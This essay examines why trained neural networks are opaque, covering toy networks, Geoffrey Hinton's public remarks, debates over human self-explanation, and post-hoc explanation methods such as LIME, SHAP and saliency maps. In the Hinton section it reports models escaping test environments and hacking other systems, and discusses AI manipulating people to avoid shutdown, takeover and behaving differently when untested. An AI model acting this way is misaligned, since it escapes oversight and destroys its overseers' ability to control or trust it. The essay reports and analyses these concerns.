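# The opacity of neural networks and the limits of explanation for accountability

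## What makes a trained neural network opaque

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, rather than on rules that people wrote. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs are close to the ones its builders want. These programs translate text, sort medical images and generate chatbot answers. The engineers who build one can print out every weight and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. A system is opaque when a person who needs to know why it gave an output cannot find out. People also call such a system a black box, meaning that they can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot see or understand its inner workings. Opacity concerns lawyers, auditors and insurers as well as engineers, because someone harmed by a wrong output will usually want to hold a person or a company responsible, and that normally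 begins with an account of what happened.

### A network small enough to read

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and one more adjustable number (the bias, counted here as a weight), and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule is max(0, z), where z is the total, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

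Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No linear formula, that is, no weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, can do this. Ma (2025), in *Deep Learning Book 6.1*, a recap of part of a standard textbook, gives the geometric reason: the two cases that call for a 1 sit at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two corners. The course exercise *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks* fits the best linear formula to the four cases anyway, and the result is 0.5 for every one of them. A middle layer of two units is enough to solve the problem:

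h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This network is easy to explain. The activation h1 is the number of inputs that are 1, h2 is above zero only when both inputs are 1, and the last line subtracts 2 from h1 only in that case. Yet neither middle unit represents "exactly one", which appears only when the output combines them.

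In practice, the −2 comes from training. Training starts from random weights, runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts each weight in the direction that shrinks the error. Suppose the weight on h2 is −1.5 and the others are already right. On the input (1, 1) the output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the target is 0, so the squared error is 0.25. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to −1.6 and the output falls to 0.4. After enough repetitions over all the examples and weights, the network may arrive at the table above. The builders chose the layers, the examples and the rule for adjusting the weights, but nobody entered the instruction "remove 2 when both inputs are on". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of these methods, compares the process with evolution.

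### Different numbers, same outputs

Other sets of weights would make the small network compute the same function. Swapping the two middle units, along with the weights attached to them, changes only the order in which the numbers are listed. A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. The units can also be rescaled. Multiplying everything going into h2 by ten turns it into max(0, 10·x1 + 10·x2 − 10) and makes its activation ten times larger, but changing its output weight from −2 to −0.2 keeps y the same for every possible input. Any positive factor would work in place of ten, so infinitely many sets of weights compute this function. A single weight, such as the −2, therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the numbers around it.

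There is also a solution that works in another way altogether:

y = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1)

This difference network also gives the right answer in all four cases, but without computing a count. One unit responds to "x1 without x2" and the other to "x2 without x1". Someone who saw only the four inputs and outputs could not tell it from the counting network. But if the inputs are 0.5 and 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0. So two networks can pass the same tests by different methods and give different outputs on untested inputs. With nine weights, anyone can inspect the network and see which method it uses.

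### What changes at billions of weights

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have tens or hundreds of billions of weights. Reading just one billion of them, at one per second nonstop, would take a person almost 32 years. Understanding them would be harder still, because each weight has a meaning only in relation to a great many others. As Demichelis (2024) points out in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, if neuron 456 produces the number 0.42, nobody can say what the 0.42 refers to. The calculations are often simple, but they are interconnected, and any link between a number and something recognisable in the input weakens from layer to layer.

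A single unit in a trained network rarely stands for one idea, so an engineer usually can't just label unit 456 "fur" and move on. There are two reasons for this. First, training penalises only wrong outputs, and the next layer works on weighted sums, so it can use an idea spread over fifty units as well as an idea in a single unit. Second, a layer can represent more ideas than it has units. Suppose a layer can pass on only two numbers but has three ideas to convey. It could represent idea A as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). To check for an idea, the next layer multiplies each incoming number by the matching number in that idea's pair, adds the two products and replaces a negative total with zero. When A alone is present, the check for A gives 1 and the checks for B and C give −0.5, which becomes 0. The same method detects B or C alone, so two numbers are enough to convey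 any one of the three ideas. When A and B occur together, however, their checks each give about 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only if the ideas seldom coincide. Most ideas do seldom coincide, and a network with far more ideas to represent than units can gain a lot from packing them this way. This makes the units harder for people to interpret, because a single unit can help represent several ideas, as the first number does for A, B and C. Researchers have methods for recovering such patterns from activations, with mixed success.

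### Sources of opacity

Scale is only one source of opacity. Jenna Burrell's widely used 2016 classification separates three: secrecy, lack of expertise, and a mismatch between the scale at which these systems operate and the scale at which people reason. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) lists much the same three as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy, and model size or complexity. The division is useful because the remedies differ. Disclosure ends secrecy, and training people or hiring experts makes up for a lack of expertise. Neither does much about scale, because even if a company publishes all its weights, its own engineers cannot read them.

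Hatherley and colleagues use another distinction, taken from the computer scientist Anders Søgaard, between inference opacity and training opacity. A network has inference opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input. It has training opacity when they cannot say how the training data led to its weights. Hatherley and colleagues attribute inference opacity to the network's size, since it has far more weights than a person can hold in short-term memory. They attribute training opacity to the sensitivity of the training procedure, which can give different weights after tiny changes in the data or just in the order of the examples.

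Either kind of opacity can occur without the other. The counting network has no inference opacity, but if its nine weights came from an unlogged training run, nobody could reconstruct which examples produced the −2. In a formula with a million entries, each a simple tally from the training data, anyone can check where an entry came from, but nobody can grasp how the entries together produced one answer.

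People who ask why a network produced an output may want to know about inference or about training. Demichelis describes an image classifier that came to equate snowy landscapes with wolves, because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. At inference, the snow in a picture led to the label "wolf". Snow came to matter during training because of the choice of photographs. A person refused a loan will mostly care about inference, while an investigator looking for whoever made the mistake may care more about training.

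### What opacity is not

A neural network can be opaque without being random. Once its weights are fixed, the network is a long series of arithmetic operations that produces the same activations from the same input, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Chatbots add randomness when they pick each next word according to the probabilities the network has computed, but this is the best-understood step in the process. An engineer can turn the randomness off, and it remains just as hard to explain how the network arrived at those probabilities.

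Opacity is also different from unpredictability. A pendulum with a second pendulum hanging from it follows short equations, but nobody can forecast its swing for long. Conversely, a network that reads handwritten digits may be so reliable that anyone can predict its output for a clear 7 without knowing how the network produces it.

Opacity is also distinct from error. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes an attempt to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that hospitals could treat the others as outpatients. Researchers tried both neural networks and software that produces rules a person can read, and the networks were more accurate. One of the readable rules would have sent home patients with asthma, who are at high risk. Asthma patients did do well in the records, but this was because hospitals gave them intensive care,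 so following the rule could have killed people. Doctors could spot the mistake because the rule was readable. The networks were trained on the same records and may well have contained the same pattern, but nobody could have found it by reading the weights.

### Three test cases

A lender might score applicants by adding points for income and subtracting points for missed payments, and keep the formula secret. The system would be opaque to applicants but clear to the lender, so opacity is a relation between a system and a person. In this case, disclosing the formula would end it. Courts have dealt with similar secrecy, though not with a formula this simple. The maker of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, treats its formula as a trade secret. Neither Eric Loomis nor his lawyer could examine how it arrived at the scores that a judge cited in sentencing Loomis to six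 years in prison.

When anyone can download a language model's weights, the weights are no longer secret and outsiders can hire experts to study them, but inference opacity remains for everyone, including the developer. Training opacity also remains, often along with secrecy, because a developer can publish the weights and still withhold the training data.

A doctor may feel that a child is seriously ill without being able to say why. By the definition above, her judgement is opaque, both to the parents and to herself. If pressed, she will probably offer reasons, but Hatherley and colleagues point out that experts' explanations often do not match how they reached their judgements. In one respect she is more opaque than a neural network, because an engineer can rerun a network on the same case with one detail changed and record every activation, and nobody can do that with a doctor. It seems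 right that the definition covers her, but then opacity alone cannot be a reason to reject a machine where people would accept a doctor's hunch. Anyone who wants to treat the two differently needs another argument.

### The objection that everything inside is known

Some researchers reject the description of neural networks as opaque. AI3SD's *Interpreting opacity*, a recorded talk that draws on the philosophy of science, starts from the puzzle that we know everything that goes on within a neural network, yet leading designers call their systems opaque. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, think the designers are wrong and that the talk of mystery helps to sell the product. They argue that people know the mechanism because they designed and built it, and that people also know what the systems are for and which mathematical function each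 is meant to approximate. They add that every computational system, from pendulums to databases, shows some surprising behaviour.

Neural networks are not literally black boxes, as the philosopher Chirimuuta acknowledges, because their builders know many features of their architecture and workings. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges thinks that we do not understand them in most of the ways that matter, but grants that we understand the mathematics for making them, since otherwise nobody could write the code.

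The best reply comes from kripken (2026), a blogger with a background in neuroscience and computer science, who borrows three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system is for, the physical or arithmetical details of how it runs, and the method that connects the two. People who build networks know the purpose and the arithmetic but mostly don't know the method. The method matters in practice. For example, an opponent who knows that a chess program looks only three moves ahead can prepare a threat that takes four. Similarly, the counting network and the difference network share a purpose and are built from the same kind of unit, but a person who knew only that could not say which of them outputs 1 for the input 0.5 and 0.5.

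Guest and colleagues also ask, in a passage kripken quotes, why we would not understand thousands of units if we understand one. kripken answers that groups of units can do what single units cannot, and that large enough networks can in principle carry out any computation. This is true but does not quite settle the matter, because the counting network also does something no single unit can do, and it is easy to understand. The extra power of groups means there is a method to discover, but the discovery is hard only at scale. Much of the dispute, as kripken recognises, is about the word "understand". Guest and colleagues are entitled to use it for knowledge of purpose and mechanism, but that knowledge does not tell a patient why a scan came back as "malignant". They can fairly object to anyone who speaks as if networks were unknowable in principle, since understanding comes in degrees and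 the argument from scale does not imply that it is impossible.

### High-stakes deployment

How much a network's opacity matters depends on its use. A deployment is high-stakes if an error can cause someone to lose their life, health, liberty, livelihood or a large sum of money. The same program can be high-stakes in one use but not in another. For example, a classifier that confuses wolves with snow is a nuisance in a photo album but dangerous in a system that warns farmers about wolves.

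Medicine is the most familiar case. Hatherley and colleagues report that regulators have approved AI systems for clinical tasks at a rapidly increasing rate over the past five to ten years. One such task is finding lung lesions on chest X-rays, where a miss can delay treatment. A network's output can also decide whether someone gets a mortgage, and Demichelis notes that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies credit allocation as a high-risk use. ZIB, a research institute in Berlin, lists autonomous driving and medical diagnosis as areas where opacity is a serious problem. A network used for driving has to classify whatever is on the road ahead in a fraction of a second, and the people at risk include pedestrians who never agreed to use the system.

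## What Geoffrey Hinton has said about not understanding neural networks

Geoffrey Hinton is a British computer scientist and emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. He spent ten years at Google and left in 2023, partly to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

### The remarks, from 2017 to 2026

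Hinton called deep networks opaque well before he became famous for warning about them. *A.I. Versus M.D.*, a New Yorker article on machine diagnosis (Mukherjee, 2017), quotes him as saying that "the more powerful the deep-learning system becomes, the more opaque it can become". He meant that a network may get better at diagnosing a disease without doctors learning anything from it about what causes the disease.

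In a December 2018 interview with Wired, *Google's AI Guru Wants Computers to Think More Like Brains* (Simonite, 2018), Hinton said it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted on an explanation of how an AI system works. He said people cannot explain how they do most things either. Employers, for example, hire partly on gut feeling, and demanding their reasons is "forcing them to make up a story". He said of neural networks that if there were simple rules for telling whether a picture contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved that problem long ago. He wanted regulators to judge systems by their performance, using experiments to find out whether a system is biased or would kill fewer people than a human does. In 2020 he made the same point by posing a choice between a human surgeon and a more successful machine that cannot explain itself.

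His best-known remarks come from an October 2023 interview on the American programme 60 Minutes (CBS News, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*, 2023). Hinton said that researchers have a very good idea of "roughly" what a network is doing, but that once it gets really complicated, they know no more about it than about what goes on in a person's brain. When the interviewer, Scott Pelley, objected that the system was designed by people, Hinton replied, "No, it wasn't." He said that people had designed the learning algorithm, and compared this to designing the principle of evolution. When the algorithm interacts with data, it produces networks that are good at things, but "we don't really understand exactly how they do those things".

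Hinton said much the same in July 2025 on One Decision's podcast *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*. He said that nobody programmed rules into these systems, so people control them roughly as they control a child, whereas a programmer can change how ordinary software behaves by editing a few lines. A language model's chain of thought, the text it writes as its reasoning before it answers, is currently in English, "so we can see what it's thinking", but he said he would not be surprised if AI systems developed a language of their own that nobody could follow.

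By August 2026, Hinton was talking mostly about control. *Godfather of AI*, Egan's report for CNN, covers a conference in Las Vegas held shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked into other systems. Hinton expected systems to get better at escaping as they got smarter. He also said that "nobody really has a clue" what AI will be like in ten years, which is a remark about forecasting rather than opacity.

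In October Hinton told the Guardian that "we're creating alien beings" and that people have only a couple of years to adapt. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that he was also answering Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who had said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. In November Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reported that he had also called, in the Guardian, for an authority like the one that approves drugs in the United States. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports that he told Channel 4 News the same month that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind.

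Hinton makes four separate claims in these remarks, though people tend to quote them as a single admission that nobody understands AI: that people designed the learning algorithm but not what it learned, that researchers know roughly but not in detail what a large network does, that people cannot explain most of their own decisions either, and that regulators should therefore judge AI systems by their performance. Someone could accept any of the first three claims and reject the last.

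### Designing the learning but not the result

Hinton is right that nobody writes the weights, so a company asked why its model refused a loan may have no programmer's rule to look up. Its engineers may also have no line of code to correct if the model produces bad results. They can retrain it or put a filter around it, but either remedy may have unintended effects.

Developers still shape the result, because they choose the training data and decide which outputs to reward, whereas no one chose the environment for evolution. Hinton relies on this point himself. On One Decision he complained that companies train chatbots on everything they can find on the web, "including the diaries of serial killers", and said that training on good behaviour would go a long way. The companies could have chosen different data, as could the people who chose the photographs that led a classifier to identify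 wolves by the snow.

### "Not exactly" is not "not at all"

Hinton said on 60 Minutes that researchers have a good general idea of what neural networks do, but lose track of the details as the networks grow. People who repeat the remark tend to leave out "roughly" and "exactly", which can make it sound as if he called the networks a mystery.

Hinton can explain a fair amount about how neural networks work in general. On One Decision, he described how a language model handles a sentence. The model associates each word with a large set of active features, and those for "cat" include "animate". An ambiguous word such as "may" starts with a vague set, because it could be a month, a woman's name or a verb like "might". The features of the words then adjust to one another until they fit together. Hinton illustrated this with an invented verb in the sentence "she scrummed him with the frying pan".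 Most listeners take it to mean that she hit him, because the other words suggest that meaning.

This is an explanation of a kind, and an engineer can use it to work out what to look for. But it applies to every sentence that a model processes, so a particular person cannot learn from it why the model gave the answer it did. For that, they would need to know the actual features and how they adjusted in that case. Hinton gives another reason why general knowledge is not enough, which is that engineers can train a small network to copy the predictions of a large one even though the two "work quite differently" inside. The engineers can know exactly what behaviour they trained the small network to copy without knowing how the network produces that behaviour.

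Hinton's remark supports scepticism towards a company that claims to know exactly why its large model did something, but it does not justify the excuse that nobody could have known anything. The developer may well have known which data it used and where the model tended to fail, and "we don't know exactly" does not answer questions about those things.

Hinton's "any more than" comparison with the brain was a loose remark in a television interview. Taken literally, it overstates the case, because engineers can rerun a network and record all of its activity, which nobody can do with a brain.

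### Marcus on the 60 Minutes interview

Soon after the broadcast, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued with Hinton for some thirty years, annotated the transcript in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* He wrote "Fully agree with Geoff here" beside the passage about not understanding how networks do things. He added that, as a result, engineers find such systems hard to debug and cannot predict how they will respond to a new question, as they can with a calculator or a spreadsheet.

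Marcus objects to Hinton's claims about what the networks have achieved. Hinton told Pelley that these systems understand, are intelligent and have experiences in the same sense as people do. Marcus replies that they make errors that no system with real understanding would make. A chatbot could know who Tom Cruise's mother was but be unable to say who her son was, or claim that two pounds of feathers weigh less than one pound of bricks. Hinton argued that a system must understand sentences to predict the next word very accurately. Marcus thinks this is a fallacy, since a program with a big enough database can predict passably by finding a similar sentence and copying what came next. He also points out an apparent contradiction, since Hinton said that the systems have experiences as people do and then, a moment later, that he doesn't think they are conscious.

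Marcus blames CBS as much as Hinton. The programme showed ChatGPT solving Hinton's riddle about painting a house but none of the published failures. Pelley was speechless at a chatbot's story based on six words about unworn baby shoes, and nobody seems to have checked where the words came from, though they are a famous old example of very short fiction. Marcus also recalls that Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and by Marcus's count machines had replaced none of them seven years later.

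The chatbot errors are from 2023 and carry less weight today because models have improved so much, but the disagreement is still instructive. If nobody can read a network's method from its weights, nobody can settle by inspection whether it "understands". Both men argue from outputs instead, Hinton from a riddle the model solved and Marcus from puzzles it failed. A few striking answers, good or bad, are weak evidence of what goes on inside. The radiologist forecast also shows the limits of judging by performance, since reading images well turned out not to be the same as doing the job.

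### How well people explain themselves

Psychologists have tested Hinton's claim about people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the experimenters suggested it.

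Another study that Nisbett and Wilson discuss resembles Hinton's example of hiring. Participants read a job application from a woman called Jill and rated her on several qualities. The experimenters varied details in the file, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at an interview, to measure how much each detail changed the ratings. For most of the qualities, the influences participants reported bore little relation to the actual ones. Their reports did match the guesses of people who had not seen the file and knew only what kind of information it contained. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often give reasons without looking inward. They rely on common beliefs about what usually sways such a judgement, and they are right when those beliefs are right. The common beliefs about what sways judgements of intelligence were right, and participants accurately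 reported what had influenced their ratings of Jill's intelligence.

In choice-blindness experiments, participants defend choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they explained, often in detail, why they preferred a face they had just turned down. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none.

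Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found a similar effect with moral opinions, which matter more to people than a choice between two faces, in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They gave 160 people a survey and secretly reversed two of the statements after the participants had marked their agreement. When the participants read their answers back, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked.

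These results make it hard to treat a person's stated reason for a decision as a record of how they made it, but they do not show that people are always wrong about themselves. The experimenters chose situations in which nobody would think of the true cause, or in which people had little time and little reason to care. A judge who spends three weeks on a written ruling, by contrast, has notes and colleagues who may object.

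Hinton's phrase "most of the things they do" also covers two kinds of case. One is skills and intuitions that people can't explain, such as how they recognise a face or keep their balance on a bicycle. Hinton gives another example in a long interview with Yascha Mounk for Persuasion. If asked to choose between two absurdities, that all dogs are male and all cats female or the reverse, he says most men in our culture find the first more natural, and "You cannot explain that with logic". The other kind is decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a loan. Those who lose out want to know which facts counted against them, and the person who decided can sometimes be accurate about that, as the participants were about Jill's intelligence.

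### The double-standard argument

If people are this poor at explaining themselves, it may be unfair to demand more of machines, as Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They think critics hold opaque software to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because those critics overestimate how transparent human decisions are. When we ask a judge to explain a decision, we accept an account of what she believed and what she was trying to achieve, without asking about her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues argue that a machine's decision should be explained in the same way, and that at least some proposed regulations would require more than is necessary or helpful.

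In 2018, Hinton did not want regulators to insist on explanations, whereas Zerilli and colleagues want software to meet the ordinary human standard, which includes giving reasons. Hinton was objecting to a rule that developers must explain how a system works. A rule that applicants must be told which facts led to a refusal requires much less, and his argument about a billion learned numbers does not obviously count against it.

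The main reply is that a stated reason is useful even when it doesn't accurately describe what happened in someone's head, because it commits the person to something others can hold them to. Suppose a loan officer turns down an applicant and says it was because he missed three payments, though her real reason may have been his accent. He can still check whether he missed three payments. If the next applicant missed three and got the loan, he can ask what the difference was, and the officer has to find one or change her decision. Her manager can also tell her that missed payments from ten years ago don't count.

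Some experimental evidence suggests that reasons bind the people who give them, even when the reasons are invented. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly altered people's answers to political questions. Participants who accepted an altered answer moved towards it, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among those who had also been asked to argue for the answer. This only partly supports the reply, because asking for reasons can entrench a false one, and a careful officer could go on turning people down for their accents while keeping her stated reasons consistent.

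With a network, by contrast, the applicant's lawyer could, given access, run his file again with two missed payments instead of three, and then with a different name, and see whether the answer changes. But the network has made no commitment and faces no consequences if its next output is inconsistent with the last, so only the lender can state a reason and stand by it. The double-standard argument is therefore a good objection to demanding the full mechanism, which no human decision-maker could provide, but not to demanding that somebody give reasons and answer for them, because we already demand that of people in many official roles. We also have a reason to treat the machine differently from the doctor with a hunch about a sick child, because the parents can question her and she has to answer for what she did.

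### Whether the later alarm fits the 2018 position

Although he opposed explanation rules in 2018, Hinton now warns that machines nobody fully understands could wipe out humanity. Fortune (2024) attributes much of his worry to a belief that people know frighteningly little about AI, but that is the magazine's wording. His own stated reasons are mostly about intelligence and motives. On 60 Minutes he said that turning off a malevolent system might not work because it would be good at manipulating people. On One Decision he compared a superintelligent AI to a tiger cub that will grow up able to kill its owner, and said the task is to make sure it does not want to. He also mentions opacity, which makes that task harder, but a system could be dangerous in this way even if people understood it fairly well.

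His policy proposals have also changed less than his tone. In 2018 he opposed one kind of rule and proposed another. In November 2026, according to Tom's Guide, he said that companies should have to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm before they release it. That is evidence about performance, and Hinton did not ask companies to explain their models. Drug companies can similarly win approval with good trials even if nobody is sure how the drug works. The open letter that Hinton signed in October with about 400 other scientists, as Constantin describes it, calls for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record containment failures, neither of which would require a regulator to be able to explain a model's outputs.

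Hinton has changed his view of when evidence about an AI system should be supplied, and by whom. In 2018 he suggested treating AI systems as we treat people, by watching how they perform and marking them down if they repeatedly run into difficulties. By 2026 he was using thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, to argue against releasing products first and relying on lawsuits afterwards. His view on the pace of development has also changed. Fortune (2023) reported that in May 2023 he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and wanted development to continue with comparable resources devoted to safety. Kennedy now puts him firmly among those who want to slow development.

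Two of Hinton's views fit poorly with this position. In 2018 he said that people who have to explain a decision make up a story, but in 2025 he treated a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, as a view of what it is thinking. The model writes this text before it answers, whereas people explain a decision afterwards, but that difference alone does not make the reasoning accurate. The danger he fears most is an AI takeover, and he told the Guardian, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." Trials can show how often a drug harms patients because many patients take it and most of the harm is limited, but no company can collect statistics on an event that can happen only once. His proposal would have to rely on tests of something milder, such as how often a model tries to escape from a sealed environment, and on the assumption that a model clever enough to be dangerous behaves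 the same way when it is not being tested.

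## What counts as an explanation of a network's output

Hinton complained in 2018 that people who have to explain a decision make up a story. The same can happen with the many programs researchers have written to explain a neural network's outputs. Some of the explanations these programs produce convince people but have little to do with what the network computed. Separating the several meanings of the word "explanation" helps in judging them.

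### What an explanation is supposed to do

An explanation is an account of why a system gave one output and not another, while a justification is an account of why a decision was right or permitted, whatever process produced it. Knowing that the wolf classifier relied on snow explains its labels and shows that they were unjustified. A bank whose published rules exclude anyone who has defaulted twice can justify rejecting such an applicant without knowing how its network arrived at his score. In medicine, Hatherley and colleagues report, critics argue that even a perfect account of how a model arrived at "malignant" would not show that the doctor should believe it.

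Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computed, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces its reader. In the experiment with Jill's job application, participants gave reasons for their ratings that were plausible, since outsiders guessed the same ones, but mostly unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful and implausible. "It is a wolf because the lower half of the picture is white" sounds like a bug in the explanation program, but it accurately describes a faulty classifier. Readers can judge plausibility from the explanation alone, but to judge faithfulness they have to compare it with the network's computation, which they can't read directly.

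An explanation of one output is also different from an explanation of the whole model. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how a model's average output over a dataset changes as one input rises. A lender might learn from it that a higher income lowers the risk score on average, even though it raised the score of the applicant who wants an explanation. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, separate explanations of particular predictions from the study of a model's internal mechanisms, which has its own methods.

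### How the main methods work

A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces after the fact for a model not designed to be readable. The alternative is to build a readable model from the start. Four post-hoc methods, or families of methods, dominate the literature.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, uses a simple formula to approximate the network's behaviour near one case. To explain a loan refusal, the program creates many variants of the applicant's file, for example by changing the income or removing a debt, and runs the network on all of them. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the resulting scores, giving more influence to the variants closest to the real file, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. Researchers call the formula a local surrogate because it approximates the network only for files similar to the applicant's.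 LIME needs no access to the network's own weights, so it works on any model that can be queried.

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, adapts a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The calculation starts from a baseline, such as a typical applicant, and switches the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values, recording how much the score moves at each switch. The movement can depend on the order of the switches, so the method averages over all possible orders. With n inputs, the share of input i is

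φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The value v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is the change in the score when input i switches to the applicant's value after those inputs have switched. The shares always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score. In practice, v(S) is usually an average over many people in a reference dataset. With twenty inputs, each share involves more than half a million sets, so programs often estimate the shares from a sample.

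LIME and SHAP are both feature attributions, which give each input a share of the responsibility for the output. So is a saliency map, an image overlay that highlights the pixels that most influenced the output. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score for, say, "bird" would change if a pixel changed slightly. The gradient can mislead when a score has levelled off. Suppose a score rises in step with an input until both reach 1, then stays at 1 as the input grows. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, although the score would be 0 without that input. A variant called Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path from a baseline to the actual input and multiplies it by the distance. With a baseline of 0, the gradient here is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score.

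Even a faithful saliency map contains little information. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, says that such maps do "not explain anything except where the network is looking". *Signal or noise?*, an evaluation of attribution methods on networks that read electrocardiograms, gives an example. If a map highlights the T-wave, a bump in the trace of each heartbeat, the network may have used the wave's height, its shape or the interval that ends with it. A cardiologist would draw different conclusions from each.

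A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. A program finds one by searching for the closest input that gets a different decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, use the example of a Mr Smith who would have received a loan had his income been 10,000 euros higher. Whoever sets up the search decides what counts as "closest", since mathematics does not determine whether 10,000 euros of income is a bigger change than two more years at the same address.

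### A refused loan

Suppose a lender checks applicants for a short credit history and a missed payment, and refuses anyone whose risk score is above 0.4. Model A gives a score of 1 only if both are present. Model B adds 0.5 for each.

| Defects present | Score under A | Score under B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Short history only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Missed payment only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

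An applicant with both defects scores 1 under either model, and the lender refuses him. The Shapley values are calculated from a baseline of an applicant with neither defect. Under model A, if the short history comes first, it adds 0 and the missed payment then adds 1. In the other order, the missed payment adds 0 and the short history adds 1. Each defect's Shapley value is its average over the two orders, which is 0.5. Under model B, each defect adds 0.5 in either order, so both values are again 0.5.

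Both attributions are correct, but the applicant can't learn from them what to do. If he fixes one defect, his score falls to 0 under model A and he gets the loan, but under model B it falls only to 0.5 and the lender refuses him again. The averaging has removed the fact he needed, which is whether each defect raises his score alone or only in combination with the other.

A counterfactual explanation would serve him better, because it would name one defect under A and both under B. But under A there are two equally close counterfactuals, and the lender may mention only one. If he can get the missed payment corrected within a week but would need years to build a longer history, it matters a great deal which one the lender mentions.

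Attributions can also mislead when they describe the model accurately. Suppose a lender records each applicant's pay last month, including any one-off bonus, and records the bonus separately. A good model subtracts the bonus from the total to estimate regular pay. Even if the bonus has no statistical connection with repayment, SHAP will give it a share of the score because the model uses it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressor variables, and lists Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that assign them importance. A manager who concluded from the attribution that people with bonuses are worse borrowers would be wrong.

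### Sanity checks on saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised a simple test of faithfulness. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, with random numbers, starting next to the output and working back block by block until no learned weights remained. If a saliency map reflects what the network has learned, it should degrade as more of the weights are replaced.

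When Adebayo and colleagues destroyed parts of a network, maps made from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the gradients at the last of the network's image-processing layers. But maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of the network the researchers destroyed. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new images. For these networks, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, where a person would expect the highlighting to be.

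The maps looked sensible because they mostly traced outlines. An edge detector, a simple filter that uses no network or training, produces very similar pictures. People who see the outline of a bird in a map naturally assume that the network based its output on the bird.

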